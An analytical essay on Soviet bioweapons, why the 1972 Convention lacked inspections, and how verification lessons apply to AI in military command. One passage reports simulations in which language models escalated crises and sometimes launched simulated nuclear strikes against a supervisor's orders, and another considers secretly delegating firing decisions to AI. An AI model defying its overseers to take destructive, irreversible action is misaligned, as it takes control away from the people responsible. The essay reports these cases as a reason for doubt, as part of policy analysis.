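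The program was large enough to be dangerous. Leitenberg writes that by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 biological agents with their delivery systems, and that its standby plants could together have made thousands of tons. But the delivery systems depended on aircraft that could reach Alaska but not the rest of the American mainland. Other writers have reported that the Soviet Union had a biological warhead for its intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg says there is no evidence of one. The likely targets were therefore Western Europe, NATO forces there and nearby, and China.

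That was still a serious danger to America's allies and to the American troops stationed among them. A Soviet attack could have killed a great many people, and NATO would have prepared for a smaller threat than the one it faced. It is hard to judge how likely such an attack was. According to Helms's briefing paper, Soviet doctrine treated chemical and biological weapons as weapons of mass destruction, for use in retaliation during a general nuclear war. If so, disease would have added to the nuclear destruction. But the CIA said in the same paper that it knew little, and it was describing the program before the expansion.

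There was no war, and the Soviet Union never used the weapons against the United States or its allies. The people known to have died because of the program were Soviet citizens, most of them after the Sverdlovsk accident in 1979. Leitenberg also finds that virtually no proliferation took place from the program after the Soviet Union collapsed. But the violation exposed the West, and Europe above all, to a risk it had not agreed to and did not understand. The West escaped harm by luck, so its escape is a weak defense of the policy.

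The geography helps Wheeler's argument in one respect. An American president would almost certainly have used nuclear weapons after a biological attack that devastated American cities, but he might have hesitated after an outbreak among allied troops in Germany, with Soviet missiles aimed at the United States. So the American nuclear threat was least convincing where Soviet biological weapons could reach.

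A few pounds of slow-acting American agents would have done little to fill that gap, though. The United States also had conventional forces, chemical weapons and short-range nuclear weapons in Europe, all of which would have taken effect sooner. In the debate over chemical weapons, some officials argued that keeping a lesser weapon for retaliation might encourage an attack, because the enemy would expect a lesser response. The same argument applies to biological weapons.

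### Whether an American arsenal would have restrained Moscow

Wheeler claimed that American weapons would deter a Soviet attack, not that they would stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The history suggests that they would not have stopped it. The two programs existed side by side for 26 years, and the secret decree of 1967 suggests that Moscow responded to the American program by trying to match it.

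If anything, Soviet scientists seem to have taken ideas from the American program. Leitenberg notes that nearly every line of research in the Soviet program after 1972 could already be seen in the American one before 1969. He also blames the Defense Department for publishing technical details so carelessly that the Soviet Union could apparently obtain and copy them. A larger American program that continued into the 1970s would have given Soviet scientists more to copy.

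A defender of the arsenal could reply that these 26 years were not a fair test. Tucker writes in Issues in Science and Technology that the American program had only just reached fruition when Nixon ended it, so Moscow never faced a mature American arsenal for long. That may be true, but the Soviet government had tried to match a weaker American program and would probably have tried to match a stronger one too. Keeping the weapons might have made a Soviet attack on Europe slightly less likely, but it is hard to see how it would have made the Soviet program smaller.

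### Human commanders against a faster rival

The same worry applies to AI. Suppose two states promise that human officers will decide when to fire, and one of them secretly lets AI systems do it. In a clash between fleets, the cheating state could find, select and shoot at targets while its rival's officers were still reading reports, and the rival might not discover the violation until it had lost.

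Military planners already accept that speed matters. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon strategy meant to connect information and forces across the armed services. AI would sort and analyze incoming information with increasing speed and autonomy so that commanders could act sooner. The strategy includes integrating nuclear command, control and communications. Its stated purpose is to help commanders decide, not to replace them, but the investment in speed suggests that the military expects slower decisions to put it at a disadvantage.

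Fujimoto and Benz favor arms control, but their discussion of verification also lends the critics some support. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles measured neutron emissions to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. AI has no comparable physical signature, and methods for examining the inner workings of a model are not yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that researchers should develop better methods. Codevilla's premises imply that a state should not sign an agreement until those methods exist, and perhaps not even then.

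It is less clear that the state that secretly delegates would win. Fujimoto and Benz recount a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All of them escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, Xu and colleagues found that models sometimes launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Companies have since replaced these models, and simulated crises differ from real wars, but the results are still a reason to doubt that faster decisions would always be better ones for the state that relied on them.

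Even so, the danger of one-sided restraint looks greater for military command than it was for biological weapons. The Soviet weapons were slow to take effect and could not reach most of the United States, and the American nuclear arsenal at least partly deterred their use. Faster command could give a rival an advantage in every battle of a conventional war, including many too small for a nuclear threat to be believable.

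A state could protect itself by doing what Wheeler wanted to do with Pine Bluff. It could keep humans in command but still build and test the AI systems, so that it could switch to them within weeks if it caught its rival cheating. It would have to start early because, although copying the software would be quick, learning when to trust it and training officers to work with it could take years. But these preparations would look to the rival much like secret delegation, and the rival would then have Wheeler's reasons for making preparations of its own.

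## The view that the treaty failed for lack of inspection

Wheeler wanted to keep biological weapons partly because nobody knew what the Soviet Union had. Other critics cite the same uncertainty but blame the treaty for lacking inspections. They think Nixon was right to give up the weapons and the superpowers were right to ban them. Smithson (2025), who has visited 16 former Soviet weapons sites, complains in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that governments have still not added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, although United Nations inspectors forced Iraq to admit that it had made such weapons.

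A lack of inspection explains the treaty's failure only if Moscow would have accepted inspectors and those inspectors could have found violations.

### How the treaty came to have no inspectors

Britain presented its draft treaty in Geneva on 10 July 1969, along with a draft resolution for the UN Security Council, according to the report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1969), which negotiated the treaty. Historians disagree about whether the draft provided for on-site verification. Leitenberg writes that it did and that the Americans and Soviets later deleted the provision, while Tucker and Mahan write that it did not.

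The text mostly supports Tucker and Mahan. Article III of the draft gave nobody the right to visit laboratories or factories regularly. It provided for investigations after a complaint. A state that believed an enemy had used biological weapons against it could go to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate and report to the Security Council. A state that only suspected another of making or keeping the weapons had to complain to the Security Council instead. Leitenberg is right that the final treaty lost something by leaving out the Secretary-General's investigations. His investigators might well have visited the scene of an attack, but they would not have entered a Soviet institute in peacetime.

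The minister responsible for the draft, Fred Mulley, said as much in Parliament that month. Hansard (1969) records that another member asked him whether Article III could allow action before a complaint. Mulley promised to look at the idea but said it was impossible to have an inspection beforehand that "would guarantee no possible illicit manufacture was taking place". An inspection system that caught only half of all violations would have fallen far short of that very high standard, but it would still have made a large secret program much riskier to run. In August, Japan proposed that scientists study how to verify bans on production and stockpiling. The final treaty has no system for verifying them.

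The Soviet Union and its allies had their own draft, which covered chemical and biological weapons together. In 1970 Poland introduced a paper, written with Hungary and Mongolia, on a "safeguard clause" for that draft at the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament. The clause would have sent complaints to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The Soviet government generally treated foreign inspectors as spies and did not accept intrusive inspections on its territory until the second half of the 1980s. The complaint procedure in the final text, which the superpowers settled in 1971, followed the Soviet bloc's approach.

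The United States had less reason than usual to object to a treaty without inspections. A government that trades away a weapon wants to know that the other side is giving up its own, but the United States had already disarmed, so signing required little more of it. It also had nothing left to offer in return for inspections, and insisting on them would probably have meant no treaty.

The renunciation made a weak treaty easier to accept, which is awkward for anyone who praises the renunciation and blames the treaty. But if the United States had kept its biological weapons, it probably still would not have secured inspections. It kept thousands of nuclear weapons throughout this period, and its May 1972 missile agreement with Moscow had no on-site inspections.

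If Leitenberg's date is right, the Soviet leadership approved the biological weapons program's expansion at the end of 1971, when it already knew that the treaty would have no inspectors. That fits the view that weak verification encouraged cheating. But the secret program may also have contributed to the weak verification, since it gave the Soviet government an obvious reason to keep inspectors out.

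### Complaints that the accused could block

Besides consulting the others, a member of the Convention that finds another in breach may complain to the Security Council under Article VI (treaty text published by Kenya's Interior Ministry, 2024). The complaint should include all possible evidence. The Council may then open an investigation, and every member promises to cooperate with the investigation.

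The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China are permanent members of the Council, and any of them can veto a substantive decision, including a decision to investigate. A complaint about a small country could go ahead if all five allowed it, but one about the Soviet Union needed Soviet consent. The UN Charter requires parties to some kinds of dispute to abstain from voting, but governments have rarely enforced that rule, and a permanent member can contest whether it applies.

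The procedure also requires a complaining state to present its evidence too early, before it can get the investigation it needs to obtain proof. After the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States asked Moscow for an explanation but did not take the case to the Council.

Russia made the first formal complaint under Article VI in 2022, when it accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine. The United States, Britain and France voted against an investigation. Only Russia and China voted for one, so the proposal would have failed even without a veto.

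### The inspections of 1992 to 1996

The best chance to repair the treaty came after the Soviet Union collapsed. American and British experts had made a first round of visits in 1991, and Yeltsin had promised to end the program. In September 1992, after more scientists had defected, the American and British governments said the program was continuing and pressed Russia into signing a Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Leitenberg writes that Russia agreed in the statement to open the Defense Ministry's biological facilities. In return, Russian experts could visit Western sites.

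Western experts made more visits to the program's nominally civilian sites in 1993 and 1994. Including the 1991 visits, they saw seven sites. Their hosts had time to prepare, but Smithson reports that the experts still noticed fortified buildings, test chambers, and safety precautions far stricter than the work the hosts described would have required. The experts also concluded that the Russians were misrepresenting their research on plague.

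The visitors never got into the military laboratories. According to Leitenberg, Russian negotiators ran the talks "into the ground" between 1993 and 1996, when the parties gave up. President Clinton appealed to Yeltsin repeatedly, but Yeltsin had lost interest.

Smithson also blames London and Washington, which she thinks put too little political and economic pressure on Moscow after what their experts had seen. Her criticism is similar to Wallop's complaint about democracies that detect violations. In the mid-1990s, the West also wanted other things from Yeltsin.

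Funding civilian work worked better than the agreement. The United States and the European Union paid to convert Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites, and Leitenberg writes that this gave them enough access to be sure those sites were now doing legitimate research and business. A struggling institute had a reason to let in foreigners who were paying its salaries.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

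Meanwhile, the Convention's members were trying to add inspections to the treaty itself. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Rolling Text of a Protocol to the Convention* is one draft from these talks, which began in the 1990s. It has articles on definitions and compliance measures, with square brackets around wording the negotiators had not settled. Under the version being discussed by 2001, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants, a new international organisation would have sent staff to visit some of them, and any member could have asked for an investigation of a suspected violation.

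In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol, and the negotiations stopped. The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

Inspections can be both too weak to catch a cheat and too intrusive to accept. A visitor on a short, announced tour might miss a hidden weapons project and still learn how a company makes its best-selling vaccine. The United States, with its large drug industry and biodefense program, had more to expose than most countries.

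The American objection gave too little weight to what declarations alone can do. If the protocol had been in force in 1980, Moscow would have had to declare its big standby plants and receive visitors there, or omit them and hope that no satellite photograph or defector drew attention to them. Either choice would have been more dangerous than saying nothing, as it could without the protocol. The protocol would not have guaranteed compliance, but Soviet officials running a program with dozens of sites would have had many more chances to make a mistake.

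### The price of letting inspectors in

In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation for failures like these. They ask why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons. Two rivals that both build weapons and end up evenly matched have each spent a great deal without gaining an advantage. They could have agreed on the same balance and saved the money.

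Coe and Vaynman think that monitoring is the main obstacle. An agreement has to meet two conditions:

1. Inspectors must see enough to catch a violation before the cheating state gains much from it.
2. They must not see so much that the other side learns how to attack or defeat the state they are inspecting.

If the first condition requires more access than the second allows, no inspection scheme will satisfy both governments, even if both sincerely want to disarm. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this conflict in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's spending on arms in the past two centuries.

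To confirm that a military laboratory worked only on vaccines, inspectors would have to search its records, question its staff and find out which diseases it studied and why. They would then also know which diseases the country's soldiers had no protection against, which is the information an attacker would most want. An honest government could therefore turn inspectors away, so a refusal is only weak evidence of cheating.

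If Coe and Vaynman are right, the treaty's negotiators did not simply forget to include inspections or lack the nerve to demand them. But the theory does not show that the lack of inspections can never be fixed. Governments can agree to cover sensitive equipment, limit where inspectors go or let them take only certain measurements, which gives inspectors more evidence for each secret exposed. The theory also does not address a state that refuses access because it is guilty, as the Soviet Union was.

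### Missile silos and fermenters

Some weapons are much easier to inspect than others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, try to explain why in "Dual Use Deception" (2023). They compare technologies on distinguishability and on integration, which is how deeply the technology is built into the civilian economy and the rest of the armed forces. Low distinguishability means that inspectors need more access, and high integration makes any added access more harmful to the country being inspected.

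A missile silo is easy to identify because it has no civilian use. Satellites can count silos from orbit, which is why the superpowers could limit missile launchers in 1972 without inspectors. Any inspectors would have seen little besides missiles, because they would have visited a few hundred isolated military sites.

Companies use fermenters, which are tanks for growing microorganisms, to make beer, antibiotics and vaccines, and a weapons program can use similar tanks. According to CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), earlier arms-control efforts even considered restrictions on breweries. Satellites are of little help. Smithson notes that the buildings at Stepnogorsk, a huge Soviet weapons plant in Kazakhstan, gave no outward sign of what was inside. Even an inspector standing next to a tank would need samples, production records and an explanation of who had ordered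 the product to know what was in it. Because so many firms own fermenters, a thorough inspection system would have to collect this information from a great many legitimate companies that have trade secrets to protect.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that arms control is hardest for technologies like this one, whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which are highly integrated into the military and the civilian economy. Inspectors then need the most access where granting it would do the inspected state the most harm.

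But governments have some control over how integrated a program is. The older Soviet institutes belonged to the military, and outsiders could at least have asked to see them. By placing much of the expanded program in Biopreparat, the Soviet leadership also gave itself a commercial excuse for secrecy. A treaty could make programs less integrated, for example by requiring states to keep certain work at a few declared sites.

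The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, is the strongest evidence that a dual-use industry can be inspected. Chemical companies, like biological ones, make products that could serve a weapons program, yet the treaty's inspectors regularly visit their plants. Chemical weapons are somewhat easier to verify than biological weapons, since an army needs them in large quantities and a treaty can list the main ingredients. Even so, inspectors have not made cheating impossible. In a statement to a UN committee, the United States (2025) described attempts by Syria's former government "to conceal and mislead" inspectors.

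AI systems for military command seem more like fermenters than missile silos. The software may run on ordinary computers and resemble civilian products, and proving that it leaves decisions to humans could reveal how a country plans to fight. By this theory, a government asked to prove that it was keeping a pledge to keep humans in command could have an honest reason to refuse, whatever verification methods engineers develop.

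### What inspectors achieved in Iraq

Iraq is Smithson's main evidence that inspectors can succeed against a government determined to deceive them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programs. Iraq denied having biological weapons and hid the evidence.

Western intelligence had done badly from a distance. Before the war it had failed to identify Al Hakam, an isolated desert plant that Iraq had built to produce biological weapons. Coalition bombing left Al Hakam undamaged but destroyed an infant-milk factory that had no part in the program. American analysts at first objected when UNSCOM's findings contradicted their readings of aerial photographs. UNSCOM's chief, Rolf Ekeus, brought the two groups together to review the photographs, and the analysts' readings improved.

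Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. It admitted putting them into weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who had run the program, defected the following month. The inspectors therefore deserve the credit for the first admission and part of the credit for the second. They had Al Hakam destroyed in 1996.

Events after UNSCOM left Iraq in 1998 also support Smithson, though in a different way. In 2002, an American intelligence estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological weapons program, larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no such program. Inspections can clear a country of suspicion as well as expose violations. But a new team of UN inspectors had worked in Iraq for several months before the invasion without finding any biological weapons, and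 the United States went to war anyway.

Iraq was a much easier case for inspectors than the Soviet Union. It had just lost a war, was under heavy sanctions and had no veto in the UN Security Council. Smithson estimates that about 500 people worked in its biological program, yet UNSCOM needed four years to get Iraq to admit to it. She puts the Soviet program at about 65,000 people, and the Soviet Union was a nuclear power that other countries could not force to comply through bombing or sanctions.

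Coe and Vaynman also use Iraq as evidence, but for the opposite side. They argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned would help the United States overthrow him. His fear had some basis, since American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on the services that protected him. The Iraqi case shows, against Mulley, that inspectors with time and wide access can expose a weapons program behind a civilian cover, but it does little to rebut Coe and Vaynman, because Iraq accepted that access only under duress.

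Inspectors with free access would probably have exposed the Soviet program, as even the limited visits of the 1990s suggest. But nothing indicates that Brezhnev's government would have let them in, so the realistic alternative in 1972 was no treaty. The Soviet Union would then have had the same program without breaking a promise. Western governments might have been less complacent, but they would have lacked the legal basis they later used to press Gorbachev and Yeltsin.

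### The proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had opposed a formal verification system since 2001. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a commentary by a longtime observer of the treaty's meetings, the passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no accompanying plan.

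The idea became vaguer as officials explained it. In October the United States spoke of a "suite" of modern tools for enforcement, verification and implementation. In December it held an event for diplomats in Geneva. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested using AI to help countries fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen DNA orders. The Trench notes that he mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI.

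If software could compare scientific papers, purchases and satellite images well enough to pick out the few sites worth a visit, inspectors would need less access to everything else. That would ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe but not remove it, since a cheating government could falsify its records and somebody would still have to visit the sites. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification regime to which the members have not agreed. Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, likewise thinks that AI alone cannot fill the gap, but sees value in the political signal. The signal would be worth more if Washington had dropped its old reservations.

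It does not seem to have done so. Since 2022 a working group of the Convention's members has been drafting measures to strengthen the treaty, including a new group to develop possibly legally binding ways to verify compliance. At the August 2026 session the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva. By the end of that week, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft, including most of what the new group would discuss on verification.

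None of these agreements is final until the members accept the whole report. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) expresses doubt that the August session made enough progress to finish on time. The working group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. If it succeeds, the members will have agreed to hold more talks about verification, not to admit inspectors. The group decides by consensus, so any country that does not want inspections can block even an agreement to keep talking. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and in December 2025 Russia blocked the adoption of an agenda at the members' annual meeting.

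## What each government could see of the other's program

Without inspectors, Washington and Moscow had to judge each other's programs from whatever evidence they could find, and Moscow had much more of it. In slides for CISSM, the University of Maryland's center for international and security studies, Leitenberg notes that American laboratories published a great deal in the 1960s about the diseases they worked with, and that Moscow knew of American field tests going back to 1949. After 1969 the American government also had a reason to show foreigners what it was giving up, while the Soviet government wanted to hide its program even from most of the people who worked in it.

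### Disposal in front of witnesses

A month after Nixon's announcement, his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, was worried about whether foreigners would continue to believe it. On 22 December 1969 he urged Kissinger to arrange good publicity for the destruction of the stocks, according to Wampler. Laird sent Nixon the destruction plan in July 1970. The Army would destroy all its biological agents and toxins, including 220 pounds of anthrax, along with the weapons that carried them. The Pentagon would halve its biological research budget, from about $20 million a year to $10 million, and transfer the Fort Detrick laboratories and the Pine Bluff plant to the civilian health department.

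Journalists watched the Army carry out the destruction in 1971 and 1972. They could confirm that it destroyed what it brought out, but not that it had brought out everything. The CIA had in fact kept a small stock, which the Senate inquiry uncovered in 1975. The committee held three days of hearings that September and questioned the agency's director and a former director, Richard Helms. A Soviet analyst could have taken the hearings as a reason to distrust the American renunciation, since part of the government had disobeyed the president for more than five years, or as a reason to trust it, since another part had exposed the disobedience in public.

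The buildings were better evidence than the stocks, because the Army could have replaced a few hundred pounds of agent much faster than it could have rebuilt a factory. In January 1971 the White House announced that the Pine Bluff facilities would become a national center for toxicology. On 18 October Nixon went to Fort Detrick to turn it over to cancer research. In *Remarks Announcing the Conversion of Fort Detrick, Maryland*, he recalled that two years earlier nobody could enter without a top secret clearance. He said that scientists from any country, including the Soviet Union, could now come, and he hoped that their countries would welcome Americans in the same way. He was also pleasing the Maryland politicians in his audience, who had not wanted the area to lose the jobs.

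The Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, came to the United States in August 1972. At the start of the month, the White House was discussing a dinner for him and perhaps a meeting with the president, according to the Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log* (1972). Leitenberg writes in the CISSM slides that the Americans invited minister-level Soviet officials to see the converted sites, and that the Soviet response was "dismissive, disdainful". Petrovsky was presumably among those invited.

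This reaction was ungracious but not foolish. A minister touring Fort Detrick would see what his hosts had prepared for him and could learn nothing about places he did not visit. Cancer research also uses many of the same skills and instruments as weapons research. Soviet officials were well placed to understand this, since their own government was about to hide weapons work in institutes with civilian names.

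Leitenberg writes that Soviet intelligence was never able to find a site where an American offensive program could have been running between 1971 and 1992. Because the United States had a free press and an inquisitive Congress, twenty years of finding nothing was much stronger evidence that no such program existed than one tour was.

### The toxin decision

Nixon's November 1969 announcement did not mention toxins, and officials soon disagreed about whether it covered them. Toxins resemble chemical weapons in that they do not multiply, but the only practical way to produce them at the time was to grow large quantities of living organisms, as for a biological weapon. If toxins counted as chemicals, the Army could keep them for retaliation. The New York Times reported the dispute between the agencies, and the Pentagon drafted a paper about the article, according to the State Department's guide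 to the documents.

The disputed arsenal was small. On 18 December Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff reported 23,000 cartridges of a lethal toxin, a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating one, and very small research quantities of others. The Joint Chiefs thought that only the incapacitating toxin deserved further research. Guhin recommended that the government classify toxins as chemicals and decide their future based on how useful they were as chemical weapons. DuBridge also preferred to call them chemicals. On 31 December Kissinger ordered a review of all American policy on toxins in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, which the State Department later published.

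Meselson thought the definition was a distraction. *What Policy for Toxins?* (1970), a paper he sent to Kissinger in January, argued that the government should start from its aims and then decide how to treat toxins. He found the military case for them marginal. Lethal toxins were inferior in almost every important respect to the nerve agents the Army already had, and the United States had no great need for new incapacitating weapons because it had promised to use them only in reply to a chemical attack. He also repeated his old warning about cheap weapons and noted that no country yet seemed to have toxin weapons ready for use.

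Meselson's most original argument was that a toxin program would keep other countries from being sure that the United States had given up germ weapons. The program would need secret biological laboratories and a plant that could make germ weapons on a large scale, so Fort Detrick would have to stay classified and Pine Bluff would have to stay open. Without toxins, the Army could demilitarize Pine Bluff completely and do its defensive research with little or no secrecy. Advocates of biological weapons in other countries would then lose what he called the "time-honored argument" that the other side was making them too.

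He added that a toxin program would make Nixon look insincere, and quoted a Washington Post editorial that said the president could "scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism".

The Pentagon was looking for a compromise, and on 12 February the deputy defense secretary, David Packard, sent Kissinger a memorandum on the options. The United States could not yet make toxins by purely chemical means, and his department's position implied research to develop such methods. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of stockpiling toxins, whether made chemically or from germs. Allowing only synthetic toxins had some logic, because a purely chemical plant would not need equipment for growing germs, but a foreign government could hardly have found out from outside how the plant made its toxins.

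Nixon rejected the compromise. On 14 February 1970 he announced that the United States was giving up toxin weapons, however they were produced, and a directive of 20 February limited future work to defensive research. The White House argued publicly, as Meselson had, that producing toxins in quantity would require facilities like those for biological agents, and that other countries would have difficulty telling which of the two the Americans were making. Other scientists had also pressed Nixon to include toxins, so it is hard to say how much Meselson's paper mattered.

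Nixon renounced toxins, which he had not promised to do, partly because keeping them would have made his earlier promise hard to believe. He gave up little by doing so, and he might not have done it for a weapon that the Joint Chiefs valued more. It is still the best example in the American record of how a government can make its restraint easier to see without admitting inspectors, by stopping a permitted activity that outsiders could mistake for the banned one.

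### The research that stayed secret

The United States did not apply this principle to research. The National Security Council's secret directive of November 1969 permitted some offensive research, in a clause absent from Nixon's public statement. The directive did not define how far such research could go. An interagency committee was to review the program every year but report to the president, not to the public.

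In July 1970 Guhin told Kissinger that the U.S. government had no clear understanding of whether it needed any classified biological research, and cited some of Kissinger's own statements as evidence of the confusion. According to Wampler, the first annual review, in February 1971, found that only the design of warning systems might need classifying, since an enemy who knew how they worked might get around them. If later administrations had kept to that one exception, foreigners could have followed nearly everything in the American program.

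On 4 September 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in The New York Times that the Clinton and Bush administrations had run secret projects, including a Pentagon plan to engineer a potentially deadlier form of anthrax. Some people inside the government worried that the work might violate the 1972 treaty. Less than two months earlier, the United States had rejected a protocol that would have required it to declare more of its biodefense work.

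The 1969 clause contains the defense of such projects, which is that a government cannot know whether its vaccines will work against a new threat without studying it. That is a serious argument, and the projects did not amount to an arsenal. But American intelligence would very likely have treated a similar plan in a closed Russian laboratory as evidence of a weapons program.

Experts disagreed about whether peaceful research on disease could be told apart from military research. DIA's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a booklet from the Pentagon's intelligence agency, describes the two as "virtually indistinguishable", which made violations of the treaty extremely difficult to identify. Leitenberg (1984), in *Research and Development in (C)BW*, had already argued that people exaggerated the difficulty. He cited the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who said it had been fairly easy during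 the Second World War to work out the direction of the secret German atomic program from German scientists' publications.

Leitenberg saw a weakness in his own example, because Peierls had probably started by assuming what the Germans were trying to do and then found that their papers fitted. Somebody who knows a government's purpose can make sense of its research, but that purpose is usually what an outsider wants to discover. A suspicious government can therefore see a weapons program in research that a trusting government would consider harmless, even when both have the facts right.

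### Cover stories inside cover stories

When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons. Pravda, the Communist Party newspaper, reported that the treaty had taken effect but did not print Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction.

Inside Biopreparat, what employees learned about their work depended on their clearance. The CISSM slides describe three levels:

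- The "open legend", for local people and ordinary staff, was that the institute did civilian research. About 15 percent of the work really was civilian.
- The "closed legend" was that the institute secretly worked on defense against biological weapons.
- Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, a large virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 employees had it.

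The closed legend was that the institute did secret defensive work. This explained the armed guards and KGB officers, who were hard to account for at an institute that supposedly made vaccines for farmers. An employee who noticed them could learn the closed legend and believe he now knew the truth. Officials could tell the same story to foreigners who saw through the civilian cover, and the treaty permitted defensive work.

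The Soviet program protected the rest of its secrets through compartmentalisation, giving each person only the information he needed for his task. The institutes used post office box numbers as addresses. At each institute, two KGB departments handled security and controlled records and communications. Even in Central Committee papers, officials referred to biological weapons only as "Special Problems".

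These precautions may have worked better on foreigners than on the staff. Igor Domaradskij, who helped run the scientific side, remarked that only someone young and naive could fail to understand what the work was for. If he was right, thousands of people guessed the program's purpose. But most knew only their own part of it, and they could not easily travel abroad or talk to foreigners.

The Soviet standby plants were harder to detect than a stockpile, which can leak and whose bunkers a spy or satellite may find. An idle factory contains nothing illegal until it is ordered to start, and the Soviets planned to give that order only when a major war seemed near. Until then, an outsider would have had to notice that a plant was too large for its civilian work or find equipment that only a weapons factory needs.

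Soviet leaders worried that someone would find such equipment. When the Politburo took up the subject in November 1986, it expected negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors into the country. Officials drew up an 18-month timetable for destroying the biological stockpiles and the production lines that filled weapons, but the Defense Ministry and Biopreparat kept winning extensions, the last into 1990. The leadership did not stop advanced research, and some production was to continue until mid-1991.

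This episode is awkward for both sides of the argument over inspection. The prospect of inspections under another treaty pushed the Soviet leadership toward destroying real weapons, but it also gave the program several years to remove the evidence that inspectors would have looked for.

American intelligence was poorly placed to discover any of this. Nixon had promised in 1969 that intelligence would protect the country from surprise. Just over a year later, in its first annual review, the interagency committee called intelligence on the Soviet and Chinese programs inadequate and recommended giving it a higher priority.

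### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began to fall ill with anthrax, and more than 60 died. According to Zilinskas, a production unit at Compound 19, a military site in the city, had accidentally released anthrax spores, which the wind carried over part of Sverdlovsk and then to six villages beyond it.

Soviet officials blamed the anthrax outbreak on tainted meat. The cover story was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it from infected animals. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry replied that the Americans were harming the treaty or destroying détente. Between 1986 and 1988 Pyotr Burgasov, a senior health official and former deputy head of the Soviet biological defense program, went to Geneva and the United States to present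 the meat story.

Some capable people found it plausible, among them Meselson, who met Burgasov and other Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986. He settled the question only after the Soviet Union collapsed. He took a team to the city in 1992, and in 1994 he and his colleagues reported that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound on the same day.

The outbreak gave the West good grounds for suspicion, since a military biological site was just upwind of the affected neighborhood, but the site was closed to foreigners and the Soviet government controlled the medical evidence. The treaty required the two governments to consult each other, and when they did, the Soviet side lied. The accident may also have made the program harder to detect, because the Soviet military shut down the production plant at Sverdlovsk and moved its work to Stepnogorsk, a Biopreparat site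 in Kazakhstan where the factory had a civilian cover.

### Pasechnik's defection and the quarrel in Moscow

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Because the program was compartmentalised, a junior scientist could have described only one laboratory, but Pasechnik was senior enough to know the scale of Biopreparat and its ambitions. The British passed his account to Washington. President George H. W. Bush did not raise it when he met Gorbachev at Malta in early December.

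*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) traces the reaction in Moscow through internal papers collected by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official. Soviet leaders realized that Pasechnik could expose them and prepared for questions. In a note of 19 December, officials recorded a high-level decision to keep telling foreigners that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was natural, but they also hinted that the military compound might have been involved.

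The Foreign Ministry then tried to be slightly more honest. On 5 January 1990 it sent 15 people a draft resolution that proposed telling the West the outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. Five days later the defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected strongly. He insisted that there had been no accident at the compound and warned that an exchange would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the proposal and apologized for its "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, complained that Karpov had no right to disclose information about biological weapons.

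Each denial made it harder for Soviet officials to admit the truth. Yazov objected that even a small admission would reveal a decade of false statements. The Foreign Ministry had the most to gain from honesty because its diplomats had to face the Americans, but it could not overrule the military.

### The protest of May 1990

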